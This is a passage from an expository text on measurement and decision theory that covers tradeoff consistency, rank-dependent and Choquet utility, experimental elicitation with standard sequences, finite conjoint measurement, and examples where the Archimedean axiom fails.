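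We can also find a probability directly from the utility scale. Suppose the person thinks the probability of rain is ⅔. They are then indifferent between (900, 400) and about £711 for certain. On the utility scale, £711 lies two thirds of the way from £400 to £900, so one unit of utility if it rains is worth two thirds of a unit for certain.

Transitivity of ∼\* can replace tradeoff consistency if we also assume that a better outcome in any nonnull state makes an act strictly better. Suppose αβ ∼\* γδ and α′β ∼\* γδ. By transitivity, αβ ∼\* α′β, so there are acts f and g for which αⱼf and α′ⱼf both tie with βⱼg. These two acts therefore tie with each other, so α and α′ are equally good.

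Wakker and Zank (1999), in *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, show that several older theorems contain tradeoff consistency in disguise. De Finetti, for example, assumed that adding the same sums of money to two acts never changes the preference between them. If (α, f) ∼ (β, g) and (γ, f) ∼ (δ, g), we can subtract (β, g) from both sides of the first tie and (δ, g) from both sides of the second. This gives

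(α − β, f − g) ∼ (0, 0) ∼ (γ − δ, f − g).

Since more money is better, α − β must equal γ − δ, so equal steps in utility are equal steps in money. Improving any one of the four outcomes breaks the equality. The substitution axiom for lotteries also implies tradeoff consistency when the outcomes of acts are lotteries. Wakker and Zank use this implication to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, treating an even-chance mixture of two lotteries as an act with two states.

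Because tradeoff consistency concerns only ties, it can be empty when ties are rare. Köbberling and Wakker imagine a traveller who may fly, take a boat, take a bus or face a long delay, with these values:

| State | Flight | Boat | Bus | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ill | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |

In good health, replacing the bus with a boat is a greater improvement (0.6) than replacing the boat with a flight (0.1). In illness, it is a smaller one (0.11 against 0.55). No single utility function fits both states, and strict preferences reveal the conflict. But utility differences in good health are multiples of 0.1 and those in illness never are, so no difference in one state can exactly offset a difference in the other. Tradeoff consistency therefore holds trivially, and an experimenter who looks only for ties would miss the conflict. The theorem excludes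 this case because solvability fails.

### When the weight of a state depends on its rank

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people who face unknown probabilities can violate Savage's axioms and still consider their behaviour rational. Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility allows for this with a weighting function W, which gives every event a number from 0 to 1 but need not be additive. To evaluate an act, we rank the states from best outcome to worst. Each state's weight is the increase in W when we add that state to the ones above it.

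Suppose that W(rain) and W(dry) are both 0.4. The better outcome then always has a weight of 0.4, and the worse outcome has the remaining 0.6. If utility is √x, the value of (900, 100) is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18. This person treats the two states alike but is cautious.

The original gauge still works. All the amounts in the rainy state are £400 or more, so rain is the better state in every act and the weights never change. The sequence is £400, £1,225, £2,500 and £4,225, and each step adds 15 to utility.

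Now let the gauge be £900 and £1,600 in the dry state. Rain begins as the worse state and ends as the better one:

| Amount if it rains | Utility | Step from previous amount |
|---|---|---|
| £400 | 20 | |
| £711 | 26.67 | 6.67 |
| £1,225 | 35 | 8.33 |
| £2,256 | 47.5 | 12.5 |
| £3,906 | 62.5 | 15 |

The gauge stays the same, but how much it counts relative to a change in the rainy state depends on which state has the better outcome. The step from £2,256 to £3,906 is more than twice as large in utility as the step from £400 to £711. Treating the two steps as equal would make this person's utility appear to flatten much faster than it does.

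To avoid this, we use only comonotonic acts. Two acts are comonotonic if no state has a better outcome than another state under one act and a worse outcome under the other. We can strictly rank n states by outcome in n! ways, and all acts that fit one ranking have the same weights, so expected utility holds among them.

*Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2024) explains the restriction to comonotonic acts in terms of hedging. Mixing two acts that vary in opposite directions reduces the overall variation, which may appeal to someone who dislikes unknown odds. Comonotonic acts offer the least opportunity for such hedging. The paper also proves that, given the usual background axioms, requiring independence only for acts that vary in opposite directions is enough to ensure it for all acts, and expected utility follows. Such hedges are therefore the place to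 look for violations of expected utility.

Köbberling and Wakker characterise Choquet expected utility by restricting both the Archimedean axiom and the ties behind ∼\* to comonotonic acts. They still compare ties from different rankings of the states, because the theory requires a single utility function. If the steps were consistent when rain was the better state and consistent when it was the worse state, but differed between the two cases, each ranking would have its own utility function. The restricted version of tradeoff consistency excludes this. The result is again an interval scale for utility, with a unique W if at least one ranking gives positive weight to two or more states.

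Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory also distinguishes gains from losses relative to a reference point. Ties between acts then identify equal steps in utility only if the acts rank the states alike and no state has a gain in one act and a loss in another. The reference point has a utility of zero, so only the unit of utility can be chosen freely. Köbberling and Wakker prove their theorem for this case using continuity, and in 2003 they described an algebraic version as an open problem.

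The restrictions can also help show why someone departs from expected utility. If tradeoff consistency fails in general but holds for comonotonic acts, a rank-dependent model applies. If it fails for comonotonic acts too, but only when one act yields a gain in a state where another yields a loss, prospect theory applies.

### How the pieces fit together

The acts that fit one ranking of the states do not include every combination of outcomes. If the outcome in the rainy state must be at least as good as the outcome in the dry state, an act can pay £900 if it rains and £400 if it is dry, but not the reverse. The theorem about salary and leave does not apply directly to these acts, because it assumes that every salary can occur with every amount of leave.

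Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets*, covers the rank-ordered set with rectangles. With two states, each rectangle contains all acts that pay at least some amount z if it rains and at most z if it stays dry. Within a rectangle, every rain payoff can be combined with every dry payoff, so standard sequences give an additive representation. The rectangles for £500 and £1,000, for example, overlap in the acts that pay at least £1,000 if it rains and at most £500 if it stays dry. Both representations apply there, so they can differ only in the unit, which the two states share, and in the zero for each state. We can choose the unit and zeros so that the two representations agree on the overlap, and then do the same for all other rectangles.

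We still have to compare acts that have no rectangle in common. Wakker notes that earlier authors had often overlooked this step, which can fail for sets of other shapes. For ranked acts, he connects two equally good acts by a chain. At each link he improves the outcome in one state and worsens it in another, so that the act remains equally good and at least one more of its outcomes matches the second act. Neighbouring acts in the chain share a rectangle and therefore have the same value, so the acts at the two ends do too.

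A difficulty remains at the corners. Suppose that payments range from £0 to £1,000, that x is at least y, and that the value of (x, y) is

x/100 − log₂(1000 − y).

This value grows without limit as y approaches £1,000. The act (1000, 1000) is available and better than all the others, so no real number is large enough to be its value. The usual Archimedean axiom still holds. If the gauge is £900 and £1,000 in the rainy state, a sequence in the dry state runs through £0, £500, £750 and £875. The next amount would be £937.50, but we can't combine it with £900 in the rainy state, because the dry state would then pay more than the rainy one. Smaller gauges let the sequence get closer to £1,000, but every sequence stops before it gets there.

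Wakker excludes such cases with a stronger Archimedean axiom. It requires every bounded sequence whose steps never shrink to be finite, and he uses auxiliary standard sequences to check the sizes of the steps. Alternatively, we can leave out the extreme acts. The problem does not arise in Choquet expected utility, because the value functions for the two states are multiples of the same U. The value of £1,000 in the rainy state is finite, since it occurs in ordinary acts such as (1000, 0), so its value in the dry state must also be finite.

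### Ranking attributes that have no common scale

Rank-dependent weights might also describe choices between jobs. Someone may give a weight of 0.4 to the better aspect of a job and 0.6 to the worse one, because one good feature cannot fully make up for a bad one. But we can't say in advance whether a salary of £25,000 is better or worse than 30 days of leave, so we can't group jobs by which aspect is better.

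Timonin (2015), in *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets*, derives the groups from the preferences. Each job z defines two sets of jobs, those with at least as much pay and no more leave, and those with no more pay and at least as much leave. He requires triple cancellation to hold in at least one of these sets. Triple cancellation is the rule about three ties and a fourth, restated for weak preferences. Together with his other axioms, this requirement divides all jobs into two regions, each with an additive representation.

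*Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2018) gives the extension to more attributes and joins the regions by counting steps in standard sequences. One of its axioms implies that a standard sequence in one region is also a standard sequence in another, as far as both regions contain it. The ratios of the step counts are therefore the same in both regions. Once the two scales have a common zero, they can differ only in their units, like the utility functions for different states.

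We have less freedom in choosing these scales than in choosing those for ordinary trade-offs. With an additive value function, we could choose the zeros for salary and leave separately. In Timonin's theorem for two attributes, if the weights of the single attributes lie strictly between 0 and 1 and do not sum to 1, the scales share both their zero and their unit. We can then say that a given salary contributes more than a given amount of leave, because the rate at which the person trades salary against leave changes abruptly where the two contributions are equal, and we can find this point from the person's choices. If only the better attribute counts, or only the worse, there are no trade-offs to measure and the scales are ordinal.

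### Equal steps in attitudes to ambiguity

Standard sequences can also measure a person's attitude to ambiguity, or not knowing the probabilities. In smooth ambiguity models, a person considers several possible probability models of the world. They calculate an act's expected utility under each model, apply an increasing function φ to it, and average the results, weighting each model by how plausible it seems. The curvature of φ represents their attitude to ambiguity.

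*Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* groups states into cells, one for each probability model. The utilities come from lotteries with known probabilities, so only the steps in φ remain to be measured. An improvement in one cell equals an improvement in another if making the first and undoing the second leaves the act as good as before. The axioms, which exclude infinite, strictly bounded standard sequences, give each cell its own scale.

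To find a common unit, the proof matches each small improvement of size x in one cell with an equally great improvement of size h(x) in a reference cell. Two adjacent improvements in the first cell match two adjacent improvements in the other, so

h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y).

An increasing function with this property has the form h(x) = λx for small x, and multiplying the first cell's scale by λ converts it to the reference unit. Another axiom requires the ranking of changes to be the same in every cell. Like tradeoff consistency, this axiom makes the scales multiples of a single φ, and the multiples give the weights of the cells.

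The construction needs at least three cells, so that a change in one can offset the net effect of changes in the other two. It also starts again at each overall level of utility, because a person's beliefs and attitude to ambiguity may both change as they become better off.

### Measuring utility in experiments

Wakker and Deneffe elicited standard sequences of this kind in 1996. With a starting amount x₀ and four further amounts x₁, …, x₄, they could set U(xⱼ) = j/4. The method's main advantage over lotteries is that it does not depend on how people weight probabilities.

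The cautious person gives a weight of 0.4 to the better outcome of an even chance, so an even chance of £2,500 or £400 has a utility of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 for them, the same as £1,024 for certain. If we assumed expected utility, we would place £1,024 halfway between £400 and £2,500 in utility, but it is only 0.4 of the way up from £400. The standard sequence £400, £1,225, £2,500 correctly puts the midpoint at £1,225.

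Once we have the midpoint, we can also measure the weights. If a lottery that pays £2,500 with some probability and £400 otherwise is as good as £1,225 for certain, that probability must have a weight of exactly one half. Köbberling and Wakker cite work showing that acts with two outcomes are enough to determine both the utility function and the weighting function, including experiments published in 2000 by Abdellaoui and by Bleichrodt and Pinto.

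This advantage matters for the dispute about the shape of utility for losses. Economists have usually assumed that utility is concave for losses as well as gains, so that each further pound lost hurts more than the last. Psychologists found convex utility for losses, which means that each further pound lost hurts less. But traditional methods could not separate the shape of utility from the weighting of probabilities. According to Köbberling and Wakker's 2004 paper, Fennema and van Assen used standard sequences in 1998 and found more convexity than concavity. This supports the psychologists, and probability weighting cannot explain it, provided the weights stayed the same throughout each sequence.

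Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker used the tradeoff method to derive utilities from choices under risk, and compared them with utilities from direct judgements of strength of preference. Köbberling and Wakker report that the two agreed well. For money, this weakens Baccelli and Mongin's doubt that utilities from choices under risk measure strength of preference, but it does not show that the two kinds of utility would also agree for outcomes such as health, or for every individual.

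Experimenters can test tradeoff consistency by measuring the same steps with two different gauges. Köbberling and Wakker describe an informal experiment with even-chance gambles over money. The experimenter first built a sequence x₁, …, x₄ from x₀ = 10,000, with 1,000 and 8,000 as the gauge. After some other questions, which made the first answers harder to remember, the experimenter chose an amount g above x₄ and found the larger amount G for which

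(g, x₁) ∼ (G, x₀).

The pair g and G then served as the gauge for a second sequence, which also started from x₀ and x₁. If tradeoff consistency holds, the second sequence repeats the first. Comparing the two is also a good test of Choquet expected utility, because the amounts are the better outcomes of the gambles in the first sequence and the worse outcomes in the second, so the comparison covers different rankings of the states.

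The stakes grow quickly in the same design. For someone with utility √x, x₄ would be about 110,000. Few experimenters could pay such sums, so they must either use hypothetical questions or keep the gauge small.

Köbberling and Wakker also suggest that the questions encourage people to weigh advantages against disadvantages instead of using cruder rules of thumb. If so, the method may measure more considered preferences, but these may differ from the ones that guide everyday choices.

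### Errors along the chain

A common objection to the method is that each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake affects every later answer. Suppose the person with equally likely states says £1,000 instead of £900 in the first round, and answers correctly after that. The remaining answers become £1,732 and £2,665 instead of £1,600 and £2,500. The error grows in pounds, from £100 to £132 to £165, but it stays at 1.62 in utility, so only the first step has the wrong size.

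It also matters less when we compare positions within the sequence. With three steps, we would place the first two amounts at 0.333 and 0.667 of the way between the endpoints, when their true positions are 0.368 and 0.684.

If every answer contains an independent random error, the errors accumulate, but they also affect the endpoint that we use for comparison. Let n be the number of steps, δ their intended size and σ the standard deviation of the error in each step, all measured in utility. When the errors are small, the position of the j-th mark has a standard deviation of approximately

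σ√(j(n − j)/n) / (nδ).

The typical error, as a fraction of the range, is largest in the middle of the sequence, where it is σ/(2δ√n). Adding steps of the same size therefore reduces this fraction. If σ is a tenth of a step, the typical error at the midpoint is 2.5 per cent of the range with 4 steps and 1.25 per cent with 16.

Dividing a fixed range into smaller steps has the opposite effect if the errors do not shrink with the steps. Suppose that the range is 30 units of utility and σ is 1:

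| Number of steps | Size of each step | Typical error at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 3.3% of the range |
| 16 | 1.875 | 6.7% of the range |
| 36 | 0.83 | 10% of the range |

The limit argument requires ever smaller steps, but someone working with imperfect answers should stop early. Repeated halving is safer than a long chain because the error in each new midpoint is the average of its two neighbours' errors plus any error from the new question. If no question adds an error of more than one unit, ten rounds of halving divide the range into 1,024 steps with no error above ten units.

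A systematic error is harmless if it adds the same amount of utility each time, because the steps are still equal. But if someone always asks for 10 per cent more money than they need, starting from £400, the steps in utility are 11.5, 12.0 and 12.6 instead of 10 each, and they continue to grow. People may also have a reason to exaggerate. If they know that each answer will become a prize in the next question, and that the experimenter will play out one of the gambles for real money, a higher answer improves the later gambles.

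*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) describes methods that start with a set of possible utility functions and use each choice between gambles to narrow it down. The analysis assumes that no answer is wrong, because a single wrong answer may remove the true utility function from the set, and later questions would then narrow down a set that no longer contains it. In a standard sequence, a mistake distorts one step, but later steps can still be correct.

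*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) uses maximum likelihood to estimate the utility function and the size of the errors together. The method can also assume that utility is increasing and concave. The numerical tests use a simulated decision maker whose true utility is known, so the estimates can be compared with it. Such tests show how well the method recovers utility when errors follow the assumed pattern, but real people may make errors of another kind. The method also relies on known probabilities and expected utility, assumptions that standard sequences were meant to avoid.

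## Finite and discrete sets of options

An employer with four pay grades and three amounts of leave offers only twelve different jobs. A standard sequence of salaries has at most four members, because every step is greater than zero and so no salary can occur twice. The Archimedean axiom therefore holds automatically. But we can't refine a measurement any further once the gauge consists of the two closest amounts of leave. Whether a person's values still form an interval scale depends on which jobs they consider equally good.

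### Equally spaced levels

In the simplest case, moving up one level on one attribute always makes up for moving down one level on the other. Krantz and his co-authors used this case in their 1971 book to introduce the measurement of trade-offs. For example, suppose a person values a job at the square root of its salary in thousands of pounds plus a tenth of its days of leave, and the employer offers £16,000, £25,000 or £36,000 with 20, 30 or 40 days. Each step up in salary or leave then adds 1 to the job's value. We can score each salary and each amount of leave by the number of levels below it, which is 0, 1 or 2, and add the two scores. This measures the job's value as a whole number of steps, and we need no limit argument.

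Krantz and his co-authors warn that levels are hardly ever equally spaced by accident, so an experimenter normally has to choose them. After choosing two salaries and one amount of leave, they have to find every other level by looking for ties. Any ties not used in the search are predictions that may turn out false.

Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, shows that equal spacing also follows from assumptions that look much weaker. Suppose that preferences form a weak order and satisfy independence and restricted solvability, and that at least two attributes matter. Suppose also that there is a gap, for example two salaries a and b, with b better and no salary ranked between them. Let p be an amount of leave and q the next amount above it.

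If (b, p) were better than (a, q), then (a, q) would rank between (a, p) and (b, p). By restricted solvability, some salary s would satisfy (s, p) ∼ (a, q), and s would rank between a and b, where there is no salary. If (a, q) were better than (b, p), the same argument would give an amount of leave between p and q. So the two jobs must tie:

(b, p) ∼ (a, q).

The first half of this argument works for any improvement in leave, so no improvement in leave can be worth less than the gap in salary. Therefore, if one attribute has even a single gap, every attribute that matters must have gaps, all of the same size. In an infinite set, such as all whole numbers of days, we also need the Archimedean axiom to ensure that we can reach every level by counting.

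Wakker's theorem requires neither the Thomsen condition nor the stronger form of independence for combinations of attributes. If more of each attribute is always better, even ordinary independence holds automatically. The theorem relies mainly on restricted solvability. In the earlier example, the person who values long holidays more on a higher salary has preferences over nine jobs that satisfy independence but have no additive representation. These preferences violate restricted solvability because the job (36, 30) scores 3, which is between the scores of (16, 40) and (25, 40), but the employer offers no salary between £16,000 and £25,000 that would produce a tie. For a short list of options, restricted solvability is therefore a strong claim about the person's preferences, and we can check it by going through the list.

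### Unequal levels with a unique scale

The levels do not have to be equally spaced for the scale to be unique. Suppose that two attributes each have the levels 0, 1, 2 and 4, and that a person ranks pairs by their sum. Restricted solvability fails, because (2, 1) is better than (2, 0) and worse than (4, 0), but there is no level 3 to match it. Even so, the ranking contains these five ties:

(1, 0) ∼ (0, 1),

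(2, 0) ∼ (1, 1),

(0, 2) ∼ (1, 1),

(4, 0) ∼ (2, 2),

(0, 4) ∼ (2, 2).

We set v₁(0) = v₂(0) = 0 and v₁(1) = 1. The first tie then gives v₂(1) = 1, the next two give v₁(2) = v₂(2) = 2, and the last two give v₁(4) = v₂(4) = 4. We could choose three of the eight values freely (two zeros and a unit), and the five ties provide the five independent equations needed to find the rest.

Fishburn and Roberts (1988), in *Unique finite conjoint measurement*, analyse uniqueness by asking which ties correspond to linearly independent equations. In a finite set, strict preferences cannot replace ties. If the ties leave some value free to vary, we can change it slightly without reversing any strict preference, because the finitely many strict preferences have a smallest margin. In an infinite set, ever finer strict comparisons can narrow a value down to a single number.

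*Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) addresses the same question for ranked differences. With n + 1 options, there are n gaps between neighbours, and we need n − 1 independent ties to fix their relative sizes. This is why we could not find the exact value of £650 when the only other amounts were £0, £100, £400 and £900. The five amounts have four gaps, so we needed three independent ties. The improvements from £0 to £100, from £100 to £400 and from £400 to £900 were equal, but this gave us only two ties, and neither fixed the value of £650.

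### Solving inequalities

When there are too few ties, we can still look for all the numbers that fit the person's answers. Imagine someone who ranks six jobs from best to worst as follows:

(36, 30), (36, 20), (25, 30), (16, 30), (25, 20), (16, 20).

Let v₁(16) = 0, v₁(36) = 1 and v₂(20) = 0, and write x for v₁(25) and y for v₂(30). Each preference is a linear inequality, and together they reduce to

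0 < x < y < 1 − x.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

| Scale | x, the value of £25,000 | y, the value of 30 days | Rise from £25,000 to £36,000, relative to the rise from £16,000 to £25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 times as great |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 times as great |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 times as great |

All three scales give the same ranking of the six jobs, but none is a rescaling of another, because a rescaling would preserve the ratios in the last column. Since 1 − x > y > x, the answers show that the upper rise in salary is worth more than the lower one, which we couldn't learn from a ranking of salaries alone. But the ratio of the upper rise's value to the lower's could be any number above 1.

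We could choose the solution that makes the smallest margin between two neighbouring jobs as large as possible, which here is scale B. Wakker refers to an algorithm of this kind, which E. E. Roskam described in 1987, as a way to test whether preferences are additive. The algorithm is a sensible way to find out whether a solution exists, but the ratio of 3 on scale B comes from the rule for choosing, so we learn nothing more about the person from it.

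Real data often have no exact solution, because a few careless answers can make the inequalities inconsistent. Krantz and his co-authors point out that if we then accept numbers that satisfy most of the inequalities, we may overlook a systematic violation of one of the axioms, so they prefer to test the axioms separately. Unlike the mere absence of a solution, a pattern of violations can suggest what is wrong with the model, for instance if independence fails only for jobs with very long holidays.

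### Scott's cancellation conditions

Even error-free answers may have no solution. Gonzales gives an example with two attributes that have four levels each. With the original scores divided by three, which leaves the ranking unchanged, the sixteen options score as follows:

| First attribute | Second: 0 | Second: 1 | Second: 2 | Second: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
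| 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

The scores rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. The Thomsen condition holds too, but only because no two different ties fit together in the way it requires. The table contains three ties:

(0, 3) ∼ (1, 1), (1, 0) ∼ (0, 2) and (2, 2) ∼ (3, 0).

If we write them as equations between values and add them, most of the terms cancel, and we get

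v₁(2) + v₂(3) = v₁(3) + v₂(1).

An additive representation would therefore make (2, 3) tie with (3, 1). But their scores are 9 and 10.

As we saw earlier, additivity rules out strict preferences in any balanced list of comparisons, where every level of each attribute appears equally often on both sides. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott proved the converse for finite sets. A weak order on a finite set of options has an additive representation whenever it satisfies these cancellation conditions for all finite lists, including lists that repeat a comparison.

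The proof uses a standard theorem about linear inequalities. If a finite system has no solution, we can multiply some of the inequalities by positive numbers and add them to get the contradiction 0 > 0. The coefficients here are whole numbers, so the multipliers can be whole numbers too. Multiplying a comparison by three then means listing it three times, and the contradiction becomes a balanced list with at least one strict preference.

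In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an infinite list of conditions for ranking events by probability. Scott's list is also infinite. A finite part of it is enough for any particular finite set, because there are only finitely many possible rankings and each one without a representation violates some condition. But someone who proposes additivity as a law for sets of any size can't state it as a short list of testable conditions of this kind. This limitation comes from doing without solvability, which lets us derive the longer conditions from a few short ones. Narens accordingly distinguishes the proof techniques Scott developed for finite structures from those for infinite ones.

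### When only some attributes are solvable

Many decisions combine continuous and discrete attributes. In medicine, for example, money and length of life can vary almost continuously, but there may be only a few relevant states of health. Gonzales proves in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* that, with three or more attributes, unrestricted solvability on two of them can be enough for an additive representation.

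To see how this works, suppose that we have already measured salary and leave, and that a person can work either in the office or at home. We find that

(36, 20, home) ∼ (36, 25, office),

so working at home makes up for having 20 days of leave instead of 25. By independence, the same is true at every salary. To check that we would get the same value if we started from 30 days, we use the fact that this person is indifferent between (36, 20) and (25, 30), and between (36, 25) and (25, 35):

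(25, 30, home) ∼ (36, 20, home) ∼ (36, 25, office) ∼ (25, 35, office).

Working at home is now worth the difference between 30 and 35 days, which has the same value as the difference between 20 and 25. We can therefore place working at home on the existing scale and add other attributes one at a time in the same way. This gives an interval scale for each attribute, all with a common unit.

This theorem requires the Thomsen condition for salary and leave as a separate axiom. With three solvable attributes, we could derive it from the stronger form of independence, but the derivation used a change in the length of the commute to offset a change in salary. Gonzales constructs an example in which the third attribute has only two levels and preferences satisfy independence but violate the Thomsen condition.

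Restricted solvability raises a further problem if salary and leave vary too little to connect the levels of the third attribute. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components*, gives an example that we can restate in terms of jobs at home and abroad. Let x and y be measures of salary and leave that each range from 1 to 2. A job in the home country is worth ⅞(x + y), and a job abroad is worth the square of that number. Two ties between the groups are

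(2, 1.5, home country) ∼ (1, 1, abroad),

(2, 2, home country) ∼ (1.14, 1, abroad),

where 1.14 is rounded. Comparing the two lines, we find that raising y from 1.5 to 2 matches raising x from 1 to 1.14. But within the home country, raising y from 1.5 to 2 matches raising x from 1 to 1.5, so no additive representation exists.

Independence does not rule out this conflict, because it applies only when two jobs share a level. Every tie between the groups is between a good job in the home country, with x and y both at least 1.5, and a poor job abroad, with both at most about 1.14, so the tied jobs share no level. Gonzales therefore adds a "scaling axiom", a special case of Scott's conditions, which requires the steps to be consistent across the groups.

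With four attributes, the solvable ones can be too weak to remove a contradiction among the others. Suppose we add two solvable attributes, each worth between 0 and ⅓, to the table of sixteen scores. Different scores in the table differ by at least 1, so the new attributes can never offset a difference between two scores, and the contradiction in the table remains.

When there are only two attributes and one is solvable, the Thomsen condition is not enough either. In another of Gonzales's examples, x can be any real number and y can be 0, 2, 4 or 6. The value of (x, y) is x + y when y is 0, 2 or 4. When y is 6, it is x + 6 at x = 0, 2, 4 and so on, but follows a curve in between, so that (0.5, 6) is worth 6.625 instead of 6.5. The curve repeats every two units. The Thomsen condition only compares points on the curve that are two or four units apart, so it holds. A longer list of ties reveals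 the violation:

(0, 6) ∼ (2, 4), (2, 0) ∼ (0, 2) and (0.5, 2) ∼ (2.5, 0).

In an additive representation, these would imply that (0.5, 6) ties with (2.5, 4), which is worth 6.5.

*Two Factor Conjoint Measurement With One Solvable Component* proves that no finite part of Scott's list is enough in general for this case. For every even number m, some preferences satisfy the conditions for lists of m + 1 comparisons but violate one for m + 2. The main difficulty of finite sets therefore remains even when one attribute varies continuously. In a special case independence alone is enough, but the resulting scales are not interval scales.

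### What observations can show about the Archimedean axiom

Three comparisons are enough to refute transitivity if someone ranks a above b, b above c and c above a. No finite number of comparisons can refute the Archimedean axiom in this way, because even if an option is better than the thousandth member of a standard sequence, the two-thousandth may be better than that option.

Even preferences that violate the Archimedean axiom can be represented by adding values when the set of options is finite. Suppose that someone always chooses the higher salary, however small the difference, and considers leave only when salaries are equal. No amount of extra leave can make up for a lower salary. But if the jobs we observe have only five salaries and five amounts of leave, we can give the salaries the values 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the amounts of leave the values 0 to 4, and the sums will fit every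 choice. With a hundred amounts of leave, we would need larger gaps between the salary values. By Scott's theorem, we can find such values for any finite set of options whose ranking satisfies the cancellation conditions.

Krantz and his co-authors nevertheless describe when it would be reasonable to reject the axiom. After a long search, we may think that no number of steps is likely to be enough and see no scientific point in continuing. A theory without the axiom may also be simpler and easier to work with. Sometimes we can also observe the rule that produces the ranking. For example, many Olympic medal tables rank countries by gold medals and use silver medals only to break ties. Anyone who reads this rule knows, without looking at any results, that no number of silver medals makes up for one gold.

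Solvability is hard to refute for a similar reason, unless we have the complete list of options. A salary that produces a tie may exist even if we have not found it. Krantz and his co-authors note that researchers usually accept solvability without testing it when they believe the items vary finely enough.

Narens (1974), in *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, shows that the Archimedean axiom also differs in logical form from most of the other axioms, which we can state in a first-order language. In such a language, we can make claims about every rod or about some rod, but not about every whole number or every class of rods. We can say that b is no longer than 3a, because 3a is (a ∘ a) ∘ a, and we can do the same for any other particular number of copies. But to say that some number of copies is enough, we would need an infinitely long sentence: b is no longer than a, or no longer than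 2a, or no longer than 3a, and so on.

Narens uses this fact to prove that the axiom does not follow from any set of first-order axioms that allows arbitrarily long sequences. The proof adds names for two rods, a and b, and the infinite list of sentences "b is longer than a", "b is longer than 2a", "b is longer than 3a" and so on. Any finite number of these sentences can be true together in an ordinary collection of rods if b is long enough. By the compactness theorem of logic, if every finite part of a set of first-order sentences can be true, then so can the whole set. Some structure therefore satisfies all the original axioms even though no number of copies of a reaches b.

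The result does not apply if the axioms limit the number of items, say to ten rods, since sequences cannot then be arbitrarily long. It is consistent with the earlier proof that continuity in Dedekind's sense implies the Archimedean axiom, because Dedekind's condition concerns every way of dividing the rods into two classes, so we cannot state it in a first-order language.

Like solvability in Wakker's ranking of 27 options, the Archimedean axiom can have observable consequences when we combine it with other axioms. Wakker refers to an example by Narens, and Hölder's theorem provides another. Its eight axioms imply that a ∘ b and b ∘ a are equal, which a single observation could refute. Without the Archimedean axiom, the other seven do not imply this. Consider pairs (m, t), where m is a whole number and t is a real number, which we rank by m first and use t to break ties. We keep only the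 pairs that rank above (0, 0), and join them by the rule

(m, t) ∘ (n, s) = (m + n, t + 2ᵐs).

These pairs satisfy the first seven axioms, but joining (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (1, 2) in one order and (1, 1) in the other. Someone who is certain of those seven axioms and finds that the order of joining matters must therefore conclude that the Archimedean axiom is false.

For trade-offs, by contrast, the Thomsen condition already ensures that the order of joining does not matter. If solvability is unrestricted, the axioms other than the Archimedean one imply all of Scott's conditions, because the terms in a balanced list cancel even if some values are infinitely small compared with others. The Archimedean axiom then adds nothing that a finite experiment could test, which supports Köbberling and Wakker's view that it is harmless in practice.

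## When the Archimedean condition fails

Preferences can satisfy every other axiom for trade-offs between attributes and still violate the Archimedean axiom. In the example below, we can construct equal steps, but some option is better than any we reach, however many steps we take.

### An endless sequence below a gold medal

Suppose a sports minister compares a country's results at the Summer and Winter Olympics with targets. The result at each Games is a pair of integers (g, s), where g is the number of gold medals above the target and s is the number of silver medals above it. For example, (1, −3) means one gold more and three silvers fewer than planned. We ignore the limit on the number of medals. The minister adds the two pairs and ranks the totals by gold medals, using silver medals only to break ties. Results of (1, −3) in summer and (0, 2) in winter therefore total (1, −1), which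 ranks above (0, 50).

The two Games are the attributes, and the pairs are their levels. Let a and b be summer results, and x and y winter results. We can check the axioms one by one:

- The ranking is a weak order, because any two totals can be compared and the comparison is transitive, as it is for words in a dictionary.
- Independence holds, because adding the same winter result x to a and b does not change the difference between them.
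- The Thomsen condition holds, because we can add and cancel pairs just as we did the values in an additive representation.
- Unrestricted solvability holds. The summer result that ties with (a, y) when the winter result is x is b = a + y − x, which is again a pair of whole numbers.

Now take the winter results (0, 0) and (0, 1) as the gauge. For every k, a summer result of (0, k + 1) with a winter result of (0, 0) ties with a summer result of (0, k) and a winter result of (0, 1), because both totals are (0, k + 1). The summer results

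(0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), …

are therefore a standard sequence. It never ends, yet (1, 0) is better than all its members. The Archimedean axiom therefore fails, and since it is a necessary axiom, no additive real-valued scale exists.

An ordinal scale does exist, because there are only countably many totals. One example is

f(g, s) = g + s/(2 + 2|s|).

The fraction rises with s but always stays between −½ and ½, so no number of silvers can make up for a gold. The totals (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) have the values 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, and (1, 0) has the value 1. As silvers are added, the value approaches ½ in ever smaller steps, although the ties require the steps to be equal.

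### Rules that only break ties

A person who always chooses the job with the higher salary, and considers leave only when salaries are equal, does not violate the Archimedean axiom for standard sequences, although these preferences seem to be of the same kind. They produce no standard sequences, because a step in salary requires the person to be indifferent between two jobs with different salaries, and this person is indifferent only between identical jobs.

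Solvability fails here. A job with £30,000 and 30 days of leave is better than one with £25,000 and 20 days, and worse than one with £36,000 and 20 days, but no salary would make a job with 20 days exactly as good as the first. At the Olympics, by contrast, each attribute includes both kinds of medal, so a silver gained in summer can make up for a silver lost in winter.

Whether numbers can represent the rule about jobs depends on which levels are available:

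| Levels of salary and leave | Additive scale | Ordinal scale |
|---|---|---|
| All integers | yes | yes |
| All rational numbers | no | yes |
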